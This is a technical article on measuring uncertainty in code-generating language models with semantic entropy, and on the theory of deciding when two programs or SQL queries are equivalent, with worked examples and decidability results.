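# Measuring uncertainty in code-generating models when program equivalence is hard to decide

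## Sampling several programs and counting how many behaviours they show

Code-generating models are language models that turn a request in ordinary language into a program. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different programs. Some of those programs are wrong, and a wrong program often runs without an error message. Uncertainty estimation for code tries to quantify how far to trust a program when there is no correct one to compare it with. One family of methods samples several programs for the same request and measures how far their behaviour agrees. These methods need a way to tell when two programs do the same thing, which is an old and hard problem in computer science.

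Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, use the example of a program that counts airline passengers strictly older than 60. Its input is a list of 15-character strings, one per passenger, each containing a phone number (ten characters), gender (one), age (two) and seat (two). Suppose a user samples ten programs for this task and has only their text, with no reference solution or tests with known answers. Some of the programs differ only in a variable name, or loop over positions in the list where others loop over the items. A couple use `>=` where the rest use `>`, so they also count passengers who are exactly 60.

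### Token probabilities and textual similarity

The measure that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to each program, which is the product of its token probabilities. Sharma and David give the logarithms of these probabilities for six programs written for the passenger request. Three correct programs from GPT-3.5 scored −584.9, −582.3 and −624.1, and three wrong ones from a smaller model scored −442.5, −850.4 and −917.7, so the most probable of the six is wrong. This is only an illustration, because scores from two different models are not strictly comparable and a longer program gets a lower probability whatever its quality. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It uses the average score per token, which removes the effect of length, and averages it over 100 sampled programs per task. Across seven models and four benchmarks, the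 rank correlation between this uncertainty score and correctness lay between −0.03 and 0.10, whereas a useful uncertainty score would have a strongly negative correlation.

Part of the reason is that the probabilities are spread over wordings. The model can write `for passenger in details` or `for i in range(len(details))` and get the same count, but splitting the probability between them lowers it for each version. The choice between `>` and `>=` is one token among perhaps two hundred, so it has little effect on an average over all of them. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this "token fragility" and tests a score that uses only the five most uncertain tokens in a program. On one model, Qwen3-14B, that score matched the best multi-sample method in the comparison with less than a third of the compute.

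Token probabilities give some indication of whether a program is correct, but how much depends on the tokens used, the language and the model. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, report results as AUROC, where 1 means that every wrong program ranked as more uncertain than every correct one and 0.5 is chance. A score based on the single most uncertain token reached 0.77 to 0.80 on Python problems. On database queries, averaged token scores reached only 0.52 to 0.56 for two of Google's Gemini models, barely better than chance. Token probabilities are even less reliable when read as literal probabilities. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) used the lowest token probability in each line as the predicted probability that the line was correct. This got a negative skill score, meaning that always predicting the average rate of correct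 lines would have done better.

Similarity between the ten texts is a poor guide to whether the programs behave the same. Ren and colleagues take two functions, FindMax and FindMin, which differ in little more than a `>` flipped to `<`. One returns the largest element of a list and the other the smallest, yet a word-overlap measure rates them as almost identical, and CodeBERT, a model that turns code into vectors, places them in the same tight group. Two correct sorting routines, meanwhile, may have hardly a line in common. Bouchard and colleagues tried a tool that judges whether two sentences mean the same, but it put nearly all the programs for a request into a single group, and the resulting score was at chance on Python for four of the five models.

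### Semantic entropy

That leaves comparing what the programs do. The method comes from work on ordinary language. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) consider a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Entropy, the standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads, is 0.94 over those three strings. It drops to 0.33 when the two Paris answers, which differ only in phrasing, are counted as one. They call this second number semantic entropy.

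For code the steps are these:

1. Sample K programs for the same request, with enough randomness that the model does not simply repeat its likeliest output.
2. Group the programs that behave the same. Each group is a cluster.
3. Add up the probabilities of the programs in each cluster to get the cluster's probability p. If all K programs count equally, p is the size of the cluster divided by K.
4. Compute H = −Σ p log p, with the sum running over the clusters.

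H is 0 when all the programs fall into one cluster, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when no two programs behave alike. Suppose that seven of the ten passenger programs count ages above 60, two count ages of 60 and above, and one mistakes the seat number for the age. With natural logarithms:

| Behaviour | Programs | p | −p log p | p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts ages above 60 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.49 |
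| Counts ages of 60 and above | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 | 0.04 |
| Reads the seat number as the age | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 | 0.54 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten programs. About 2.2 equally common behaviours would give the same entropy (e^0.80 ≈ 2.2).

The last column gives a second score that is easier to read. Two programs drawn independently from this distribution fall in the same cluster with probability Σ p², here 0.54, so pairwise disagreement is 1 − Σ p² = 0.46. (This formula allows for drawing the same program twice. Among the 45 pairs of distinct programs, 23 disagree, which is 0.51, and the gap between the two figures closes as the sample grows.) A related measure is incoherence, which *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that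 two sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly drawn input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) weights each pair of clusters by how often their outputs differ, so a program that is wrong only for sixty-year-olds counts as nearer to the majority than one that reads the seat number.

Step 3 can use either the model's own probabilities or plain counts, and for programs the choice matters. The three wrong programs from the smaller model in Sharma and David's example all behave differently, yet their probabilities after rescaling are 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. With those probabilities, the formula for H gives about 0.005, which indicates almost no uncertainty. Counting the programs equally gives 1.10, the maximum for three. (Sharma and David print the formula without the factor p in front of the logarithm and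 get 7.4, which hides how low the correct value is.) In their experiments, the equal-weight version did about as well as the one with length-adjusted probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had already found the same for answers in ordinary language. Counting also works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

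Ten samples is a common choice, but a fairly small one. A behaviour that turns up once in thirty programs will usually be missing from a sample of ten, so the computed entropy tends to be too low. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on question-answering data and applied a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The correction is based on the number of clusters with a single member. In the passenger example, there is one such cluster among ten programs, which suggests roughly a one-in-ten chance that the next program will do something new. The estimated number of behaviours is then 3 × 10 / (10 − 1) ≈ 3.3, compared with 3 in the sample.

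More samples require more model calls. Ren and colleagues found that their execution-based score correlated with correctness at −0.53 with five programs per task, −0.80 with 25 and −0.83 with 100, so most of the improvement came between five and 25 programs. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tries to avoid the extra calls by training small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether the semantic entropy would be high.

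### Abstention

Such a score is usually used to decide when to abstain, which means withholding an answer or passing it to a human reviewer because uncertainty is too high. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple rule that accepts if the score is at most a threshold τ and rejects otherwise. With τ = 1.0, the passenger request is accepted, and the user might receive a program from the cluster of seven. With τ = 0.5, the request goes to a reviewer.

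The entropy formula does not determine τ, so Sharma and David chose the value that gave the most correct decisions on half of a set of tasks with known answers, then tested it on the other half. Their best version was correct in 81.2% of cases, compared with 36.5% for a threshold on the model's own probability. It withheld a good program in 17.5% of cases. They report that it wrongly accepted a program in 0.01% of cases (0.02% in the paper's introduction), but the correct decisions and withheld good programs add up to only 98.7%, so the true rate is probably closer to 1% than to 0.01%. The percentages will not carry over to current systems, because the model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and they had removed some of its failures beforehand to balance the data.

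A low score also does not guarantee that the shared behaviour is correct. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method helps with arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, but not when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### SQL, SMT solvers and proof assistants

Bouchard and colleagues apply the same formula to Python, Java and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An SQL database consists of tables with named columns, and each row records one item, such as a passenger with a name, an age and a flight number. The passenger request becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM passengers WHERE age > 60`, in which `WHERE` keeps only the rows for passengers over 60. A join combines rows from two tables that match on some condition, for instance each passenger's row with the row for that passenger's flight. Grouping collects rows that share a value, so a query can return one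 count per flight.

Two features of SQL cause much of the difficulty in comparing queries. First, SQL keeps duplicate rows by default, so if two passengers are 64, a list of ages contains 64 twice unless the query uses a keyword such as `DISTINCT` to drop the repeat. Second, a cell can hold NULL, a marker for a missing value. Comparing NULL with a number gives a third truth value, "unknown", and `WHERE` keeps only rows whose condition is true. The condition `age > 60 OR age <= 60` therefore drops every passenger whose age is missing.

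An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. It can compare two conditions by searching for a value on which they differ. For `age > 60` and `age >= 60`, it returns 60. For `age > 60` and `age >= 61`, with ages restricted to whole numbers, it proves that no such value exists, so the two conditions always agree. If ages can be fractions, it returns a value such as 60.5. On harder formulas, it may run out of time or return "unknown".

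With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a program writes a proof in a formal language, and the assistant checks each step mechanically. This method can cover arguments well beyond what an SMT solver can handle, but it requires finding a proof first, and failing to find one is not evidence that the two programs differ.

### What the grouping step presupposes

With any tool, a check on two programs can end in three ways. It can prove that they are equivalent on every allowed input, find a counterexample (a single input on which their results differ, which is enough to show they are not equivalent), or reach no verdict. No algorithm can avoid the third outcome for every pair of programs, but the formula for H cannot represent it, because each pair must be placed either in the same cluster or in different ones.

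In practice, researchers settle undecided cases by convention. Sharma and David use a tool that runs Python programs on symbols standing for arbitrary inputs and searches for an input on which two programs behave differently. If it finds none within ten seconds, they put the pair in the same cluster. Ren and colleagues run the programs on concrete inputs and count an input as a disagreement if both programs exceed the time limit on it. Missing information therefore lowers the uncertainty score under the first convention and raises it under the second.

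The entropy score is meaningful only once we have specified what counts as the same behaviour and how to test for it. The passenger example took the grouping for granted, because a reader can see that `>` and `>=` differ at 60. Suppose we had instead grouped the ten programs by running them on a few passenger lists, and nobody on those lists was exactly 60. Nine programs would have agreed, giving clusters of 9 and 1 and an entropy of 0.33 instead of 0.80. Because 0.33 is below the threshold of 0.5, the request would have gone through when it should have been stopped.

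## What it means for two programs to be equivalent

Specifying what counts as the same behaviour takes two choices: which inputs to compare the programs on, and what to look at in the results. Write D for the set of inputs and v for the part of a run that matters, such as the returned count. Programs f and g are then equivalent if

v(f, x) = v(g, x) for every x in D.

Most definitions in the literature amount to a choice of D and v. Adding inputs to D, or detail to v, can split clusters but never merge them. The relation is also transitive, so if f matches g and g matches h, then f matches h. Clustering requires transitivity because without it, f and h could both belong with g but not with each other. Some common definitions are not transitive.

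### Which inputs to compare on

The strictest choice of D includes every input the language permits, but people rarely want that. Suppose one passenger program tests `int(p[11:13]) > 60` and another tests `p[11:13] > "60"`, which compares the two characters in dictionary order. They always agree on two-digit ages. On a corrupt record with the age "6a", the first crashes and the second counts the passenger. The request described well-formed records, so both programs are correct, but comparing them on all inputs would still classify them as different.

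Bouchard and colleagues therefore define equivalence over all valid inputs, but few requests specify which inputs are valid. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) adds conditions such as `assert n > 0` to benchmark tasks so that a test generator can discard invalid inputs.

Another option, used for incoherence, is to compare programs on typical inputs, which Valentin and colleagues draw from a distribution meant to represent expected use. The result is a probability instead of a yes or no, and it depends heavily on the distribution. If one passenger in a hundred is exactly 60, the `>` and `>=` programs differ on 1% of single-passenger lists and on 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% of lists of 100 independently drawn passengers. Calling two programs "the same" when they differ on less than, say, 1% of inputs also breaks transitivity, because small differences can add up along a chain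 of programs.

Finally, D can contain every input up to some size. A program that reads only the first 100 passengers matches a correct one on all lists of up to 100 but fails on longer ones. Automated checkers often use such a limit because it makes the search finite.

### What to look at in a run

The obvious choice for v is the returned value, but some runs never return one. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) cites earlier work with six definitions of equivalence between functions. It uses the most common, partial equivalence, which requires two functions to return the same output whenever both terminate on the same input. This is reasonable for comparing two versions of a function but poorly suited to clustering, because a program that loops forever on every input is partially equivalent to every program. It would match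 both FindMax and FindMin, even though they do not match each other. Treating "does not finish" as a separate output solves this problem, at least in theory.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a one-sided condition, which requires the new version of a function to match the old one wherever the old one terminates. The paper also defines a weaker notion, conditional equivalence, which requires agreement only where the old version already behaved acceptably, so a bug fix does not count as a difference. Both notions need an old version to compare against, and ten samples generated for a new request do not have one.

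A program can also change things besides its return value. One passenger program might sort the list before counting. It returns the right number but leaves the caller's list in a different order. Whether that matters depends on what happens to the list afterwards, and definitions differ on how much of this to include:

- *PEQcheck* (2021) compares a chosen set of output variables after runs that end normally.
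- *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) compares the final values of all the variables it watches. It contrasts this with the weaker observational equivalence, under which two programs are the same if no larger program containing them could tell them apart.

Whether two versions of a function are equivalent can depend on the code that calls them. In an example from Charalambous and colleagues, a function called `shrink` trims a box. The old version does not trim the height and the new version does, so the two versions differ. But the only caller in the example reads the width, which is the same in both versions, so their tool compares the width and ignores the height. The tool does count a new memory leak as a difference, even when every returned value stays the same.

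Finally, v might include running time. Insertion sort and merge sort return the same list, but on a million numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. At a billion comparisons a second, insertion sort takes over four minutes and merge sort a fiftieth of a second. Valentin and colleagues stop every run after 60 seconds, and under such a limit the two routines differ on large inputs because insertion sort doesn't finish. This is irrelevant to someone who sorts lists of fifty names, but it could keep a web server from working.

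### Duplicates and order in SQL results

For SQL, the input x is a whole database and the output is a table. The three standard ways to compare two output tables are as sets, which ignores duplicate rows; as bags, which counts duplicates; and as lists, which also considers row order. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions with human-written reference queries, compares results as sets by default.

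*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) has a pair of queries that shows how much hangs on this choice. Both return the names of a shop's vip customers, and `cid` is the customer number:

```
A: SELECT DISTINCT name FROM Customer WHERE type='vip'

B: SELECT name FROM
   (SELECT DISTINCT cid, name FROM Customer WHERE type='vip') D
```

Query A removes repeated names. Query B removes repeated pairs of number and name, then drops the number, so a name appears once for every vip customer who has it. With one vip customer called Noa and one called Omar, both queries return the same two rows. If a second vip customer called Noa is added, A still returns two rows but B returns three. The results can't differ on a table with a single row, because the difference arises only when two customers share a name.

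| Comparison of results | Databases allowed | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | Any | Not equivalent |
| Bag | At most one customer | Equivalent |
| Bag | No two customers share a name | Equivalent |
| Set | Any | Equivalent |

Duplicate rows inside a query can still change its answer, even when final results are compared as sets. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) describes a query that joins orders to their items and adds up the order amounts for electronics. Jane has placed one $1000 order containing a laptop and a phone. The join produces one row per item, so her total is $2000. A query that counts each order once returns $1000. Each result has a single row for Jane, but the amounts differ, so the results are unequal under any of the three comparisons.

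A SQL query that ends in `LIMIT 10` with no `ORDER BY` can return any ten matching rows, so two runs of the same query can give different results. A definition of equivalence can account for this by comparing the sets of possible outputs, as Charalambous and colleagues do for functions, but a single run produces only one output from that set.

### Missing values and rounding

NULL separates queries that most readers would take to be the same. Aref and colleagues give three ways to list the values in table R that are absent from table S, using `NOT IN`, `NOT EXISTS` and `EXCEPT`. Without NULLs, all three agree. Now let R contain 1 and NULL, and let S contain only NULL:

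- `NOT IN` returns nothing, because comparing 1 with NULL gives "unknown".
- `NOT EXISTS` returns both rows of R, because the search for a match in S comes up empty.
- `EXCEPT` returns only 1, because it treats two NULLs as the same value.

Experts can also overlook the effect of NULLs on equivalence. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020) points out that two queries an earlier publication gave as an "easy" example of equivalence return different results on a simple database containing a NULL. How often this matters in practice is unclear, but Aref and colleagues report that replacing SQL's three truth values with true and false changes the result of only one query across two standard benchmark collections, TPC-H and TPC-DS.

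Computing an average is a more everyday case. `AVG(x)` skips rows where `x` is NULL, whereas `SUM(x)/COUNT(*)` counts those rows in the denominator. For ages 40, 60 and NULL, the first gives 50 and the second gives 33.3. *VeriPIE* (2026), a system that generates several SQL queries and picks one, has a handwritten check for replacing one expression with the other.

Arithmetic causes smaller discrepancies. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so two queries that add the same rows in a different order may not match exactly. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) lists floating-point precision, along with row order and the handling of NULL, among the reasons that directly comparing result tables is insufficient for large production databases. The natural fix is to allow a tolerance, but this again makes equivalence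 non-transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 does not match 1.016. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026), a system that tries to prove queries equivalent in Lean, avoids the issue by treating such numbers as exact fractions, so its proofs do not cover the last digits that a real database prints.

Even with exact arithmetic, two programs that add converted payments can return different totals if they round at different points. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, convert each payment at its exchange rate, round it to the smallest unit of currency, and then add. Another policy is to round only the final sum. At an exchange rate of one half, two payments of 3 cents convert to 1.5 cents each, so the total is 4 cents if each is rounded to 2 before adding and 3 cents if only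 the sum is rounded.

### Equivalence under keys and business rules

In the table for the customer pair, ruling out shared names made A and B equivalent. Databases have many rules like that. A key prevents two rows from sharing a certain value, such as a customer number. A foreign key requires a value in one table to exist in another, so that, for example, every order belongs to a known customer. Each rule removes databases from D, and queries that differ in general may return the same results on every database that remains.

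Gadgil and colleagues let a user state such rules in a `HYPOTHESIS` clause. In one of their examples, each row of a table is an order line with a quantity, a price and a stored total. The queries `SUM(total)` and `SUM(qty * price)` read different columns and can return different results. If the table's only row has quantity 0, price 0 and total 1, the first query returns 1 and the second returns 0. But if total = qty × price in every row, each term of the first sum equals the corresponding term of the second, so the sums are equal however many rows there are.

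Gadgil and colleagues wrote sixteen pairs of this kind, which are equivalent only under a rule. Ten needed only keys, foreign keys or limits on the values in a single row. The other six, including the one about totals, needed rules that existing automated checkers cannot express. A checker that cannot take the rule into account may produce an otherwise valid counterexample from a database the company could never have.

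The opposite mistake is to assume a rule that does not hold. If the shop starts taking discounts off the stored total, the two sums will differ as soon as an order is discounted. A foreign key can appear in a database's description without being enforced (Microsoft's SQL Server marks such keys as untrusted). Rules that software infers from existing data are riskier still, because new data may break them.

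Zhu and colleagues show that two queries can be equivalent when D contains only the current database but differ on other databases. One approved definition of January revenue subtracts refunds issued in January, while another subtracts refunds on January sales, whenever they are issued. Queries for the two definitions return the same number if there are no refunds, but different numbers if a January sale is refunded in February. The team checked 192 pairs of a query and a business definition. In 144 of them, the query failed to match the definition on some legal database, and in 63 of those, it still gave the right number on the current data.

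### What the user would count as a different answer

The right definition depends on the request. Someone who wants a list of vip names to print in a programme would accept either A or B, but someone who will order one gift per row of the result would not. If five of ten sampled queries behave like A and five like B, the appropriate semantic entropy is 0 for the programme, where duplicates do not matter, and 0.69 for the gifts, where they do.

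If the definition of equivalence is too fine, the measured uncertainty includes differences that don't matter. Suppose three of the seven correct passenger programs sort the list before counting, and the comparison includes the final state of the list. The cluster of seven splits into four and three, and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28. This is above the threshold of 1.0 used earlier, so the request now goes to a reviewer, even though all seven programs return the same count and the user may never look at the list again. *From Benchmarks to Production* criticises BIRD's comparison for a similar fault, because it can fail a query for the order or names of its columns. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) argues that a relaxed notion of equivalence is often acceptable in business reporting, and sometimes preferable.

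Too coarse a definition of equivalence hides differences that matter. This is the more dangerous error because the resulting low uncertainty score lets the program through. Gadgil and colleagues describe such a case in their own system, which uses equivalence checks to detect SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a query through an input field. Their model compares results as sets and therefore ignores row order, so an attack that changes only the `ORDER BY` clause passes as equivalent to the intended query.

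The choice of v should include whatever the user, or the next program, needs from the result. The choice of D should also depend on the intended use. A query for one number today needs to be correct on today's database, while a monthly report also has to be correct after next month's refunds. When the intended use is unclear, a counterexample gives the user something concrete to decide, such as whether two customers called Noa should appear once or twice.

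### Equivalence and correctness

Correctness compares a program with the request rather than with other programs. Valentin and colleagues distinguish the two comparisons by assuming that each task has one correct function. They define a model's error as the probability that a sampled program differs from that function. Unlike incoherence, error cannot be measured without knowing the correct function.

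Equivalent programs can all be wrong. If all ten passenger programs used `>=`, the entropy would be 0, but they would all miscount the sixty-year-olds. Gadgil and colleagues' claim that a counterexample proves at least one of two queries incorrect holds only if the request has a single correct meaning. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous when two or more non-equivalent queries answer it correctly, and such questions are common enough to matter. Klopfenstein and colleagues found one in BIRD, about how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 and diagnosed with Behcet disease did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations, while a model's query counts distinct patients. Both return 2 on the benchmark's database, but they would differ if any patient had two matching examinations. Counting examinations suits a question about the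 hospital's workload, and counting patients suits one about the number of people affected.

Equivalence to a reference query is imperfect evidence that a query is correct, because the people who write references make mistakes. Klopfenstein and colleagues compared queries from ten SQL-generating systems with the BIRD benchmark's reference queries. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the benchmark's test, but a search found databases on which each system's query gave a different result from the reference. The team reviewed these cases and found that the reference query was wrong in 31, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

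## Where equivalence can be decided and where it cannot

Once we have chosen D and v, any two programs are either equivalent or not. Whether an algorithm can tell which depends on the language. No algorithm can decide equivalence correctly for every pair of Python programs. An algorithm exists for some kinds of SQL query, but small changes, such as counting duplicates or allowing `<>` in a condition, can make the problem easier, harder or impossible to decide.

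### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a program P, started on an input x, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly for every P and x. If a function `halts(P, x)` did, we could write a program `contrary` that reads the text of a program P, calls `halts(P, P)`, then loops forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it stops exactly when `halts` returns no, so `halts` gives the wrong answer in this case.

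An algorithm for program equivalence would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either. Given P and x, write two functions:

```
def f(n):
    P(x)
    return 0

def g(n):
    return 0
```

If P stops on x, f returns 0 for every n, just as g does; otherwise, f never returns. So if not finishing counts as an output of its own, f and g are equivalent exactly when P stops on x. Partial equivalence, which ignores inputs on which either function fails to finish, has the same problem. If the last line of f were `return 1` instead, the two functions would be partially equivalent exactly when P never stops on x.

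Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Counts the passengers over 60 correctly" is such a property, so even a perfect reference solution would not give us a general test of correctness. Fortnow (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, summarises the theorem as meaning that we can't, in general, understand anything about what a program computes. The theorem does not cover questions such as whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps on a given input, which we can answer by running it.

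### Finding a difference and confirming equivalence

If we know that two programs always finish, we can run both on each possible input in turn, shortest first. If the programs differ on any input, this search will find the difference after a finite time. If they are equivalent, the search runs forever, so it can never confirm equivalence.

No procedure can confirm every true equivalence, even between functions that always finish. Given a program P and an input x, let f(n) run P on x for n steps and return 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise, and let g(n) always return 0. Both functions always finish, and they are equivalent exactly when P never stops on x. If a procedure could confirm every true equivalence, we could run it alongside a search for an n where f and g differ. One of the two would eventually succeed, and we would then know whether P stops on x, which would solve the halting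 problem, known to be undecidable.

When programs may run forever, even the search for differences becomes unreliable. The original f and g differ exactly when P never stops, so a procedure that detected every difference would also detect every program that runs forever, which is impossible. The search can reach an input on which g has returned and f is still running, and it cannot tell whether f is slow or will never stop. A time limit avoids this problem but changes the definition of equivalence.

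If the set of inputs is finite and every run ends, equivalence can in principle be decided by running both programs on every input, but this can take far too long. With 95 printable characters, there are about 4.6 × 10^29 possible 15-character passenger records, and checking a billion a second would take about 15 trillion years. If we can show from the text of both programs that they read only the two age digits, checking 100 records is enough. Much of the theory of query equivalence consists of similar results, in which the form of the queries limits how many cases need checking.

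### Queries with negation

An SQL query without recursion always finishes, so a search through ever larger databases will eventually find any difference between two queries. But no algorithm can confirm equivalence in every case. Selecting rows, choosing columns, joining tables, taking unions and subtracting one table from another are together enough to express any condition of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence is true in at least one finite structure, such as a database.

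The proof stores a computation in a table. Each row gives a time, a position in a machine's memory and the symbol there. A first-order sentence can state that the table starts correctly, that every step follows from the one before, and that the machine stops at the end. Some finite database makes this sentence true exactly when the machine stops.

To get from there to queries, take any first-order sentence φ and compare these two, with φ spelled out as nested `EXISTS` and `NOT EXISTS` conditions:

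```
SELECT 1 WHERE φ
SELECT 1 WHERE 1 = 0
```

One query returns a row on each database where φ is true, and the other never returns anything. They are equivalent exactly when φ is false in every database, which Trakhtenbrot showed to be undecidable. The argument doesn't involve NULLs or arithmetic, and since neither query ever returns more than one row, it works under both set and bag semantics.

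### Mappings between conjunctive queries

Without negation, much more is possible. A conjunctive query uses only selection, projection (choosing columns) and joins on equality, which covers a plain `SELECT ... FROM ... WHERE` with conditions linked by `AND`. Suppose a table Booking records which passenger is on which flight:

```
A: SELECT b.passenger FROM Booking b

B: SELECT b.passenger FROM Booking b
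   JOIN Booking c ON b.flight = c.flight
```

The theory writes these with one term, called an atom, for each use of a table:

- A(x) ← Booking(x, f)
- B(x) ← Booking(x, f), Booking(y, f)

Query A lists every passenger x with a booking. Query B lists every passenger x who is on a flight f with some passenger y. Since y may be the same person as x, the join adds no condition.

Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 how to detect this under set semantics. B returns every row that A returns, on every database, exactly when we can map B's variables to A's so that the output x stays in place and each atom of B becomes an atom of A. Here x and f map to themselves and y maps to x. If B always returns every row that A does, we can find such a mapping by treating A's variables as data and building a table with the single row (x, f). A returns x on this table, so B must too, and the values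 that B's variables take in that match give the mapping. Conversely, a mapping turns any match for A in any database into a match for B. We can also map A to B, because A's only atom already appears in B, so the two queries are equivalent under set semantics.

This problem is NP-complete: a proposed mapping is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would settle the P versus NP question. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that none of the results in the 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 brought an answer any closer. But the difficulty grows with the length of the query, not the amount of data, and sampled queries are usually short. Fortnow argues in an earlier post that NP-completeness is a reason to try other approaches rather than give up, because current tools solve many practical instances.

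The test is stricter under bag semantics. Surajit Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi showed in 1993 that two conjunctive queries are equivalent under bag semantics only if they are isomorphic, meaning that renaming variables and reordering atoms turns one into the other. A has one atom and B has two, so they are not equivalent. For example, if two passengers share a flight, A returns two rows and B returns four. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem as exactly as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Most researchers believe graph isomorphism is easier than the NP-complete problems.

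*Bag Query Containment and Information Theory* (Abo Khamis and Ngo, 2019) distinguishes databases whose stored tables have no duplicate rows from those whose tables may have them. We can delete a repeated atom before comparing two queries only if the tables have no duplicates, because otherwise the repetition changes the counts. These theorems also don't cover NULL. When a booking has no flight recorded, A returns the passenger and B does not, because the join never matches NULL with NULL.

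Real queries often mix the two ways of counting, like the pair from the last section that removed duplicate customers at different points. Sara Cohen worked out the test for these in 2006 and 2009. Variables outside the output are either multiset variables, whose different values each add a copy of the output row, or set variables, whose different values do not. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* states Cohen's criterion that two queries are equivalent exactly when there are mappings in both directions that obey Chandra and Merlin's rules and also send multiset variables to multiset variables, with no two going to the same one. In the customer pair, the customer number is a multiset variable in B, but A has no multiset variables, so no such mapping from B to A exists. Cohen's criterion reduces to Chandra and Merlin's when there are no multiset variables, and to isomorphism when every variable outside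 the output is a multiset variable.

### Unions, inequalities, aggregates and recursion

Adding features to conjunctive queries has uneven effects. The table below combines the results Badia and colleagues collect with the consequence of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. In the last column, containment means that one query never returns a row more often than the other does.

| Queries | Equivalence, sets | Equivalence, bags | Containment, bags |
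|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | NP-complete | As hard as graph isomorphism | Open |
| Unions of conjunctive queries | NP-complete | As hard as graph isomorphism | Undecidable |
| Conjunctive with `<>` | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Decidable in polynomial space | Undecidable |
| Conjunctive with negated atoms | Π₂ᵖ-complete, or coNEXP-complete with no limit on columns | As hard as graph isomorphism, under one reading of negation | Open |
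| All first-order queries | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Under set semantics, one union of conjunctive queries is contained in another when each branch of the first is contained in a single branch of the second, so the mappings used for single conjunctive queries can still decide containment. *Bag Semantics Query Containment* (Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2025) places the problem for unions in the harder class Π₂ᵖ instead of NP. The two classifications probably refer to different ways of writing a query, since a union nested inside joins can expand into exponentially many branches.

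Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems of the form "for every case, there is a solution", where each solution is quick to check. Comparing queries with inequalities can be this hard because one mapping may not cover every case. Let Leg(u, v) mean that an airline flies from u to v, where u and v can be the same airport because the airline also offers sightseeing flights. Suppose a database contains legs from u to v and from v to w, with u ≠ w. Then it must contain a leg between two different airports. The leg from u to v is one if u ≠ v, and otherwise the leg from v to w is. Because the leg that qualifies varies from database to database, a checker has to go through the possible patterns of equal and unequal values and find a mapping for each.

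Equivalence remains decidable when queries contain negated atoms, such as "and no row in Cancelled matches this booking", because each negation applies to a single table lookup. The sentence in Trakhtenbrot's proof needs to apply "for every" and "not" to whole subqueries. If tables can have any number of columns, the decidable problem is still coNEXP-complete, so every algorithm for it takes more than polynomial time on some inputs.

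*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* observes that `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)` return the same multiplicities that Cohen's mappings compare, so counting aggregates need no separate theory. In 2007, Cohen, Werner Nutt and Yehoshua Sagiv published decidable equivalence tests for `SUM`, `MIN` and `MAX` over conjunctive queries with comparisons. These tests do not cover nested aggregates or a `HAVING` clause, which filters groups by their totals.

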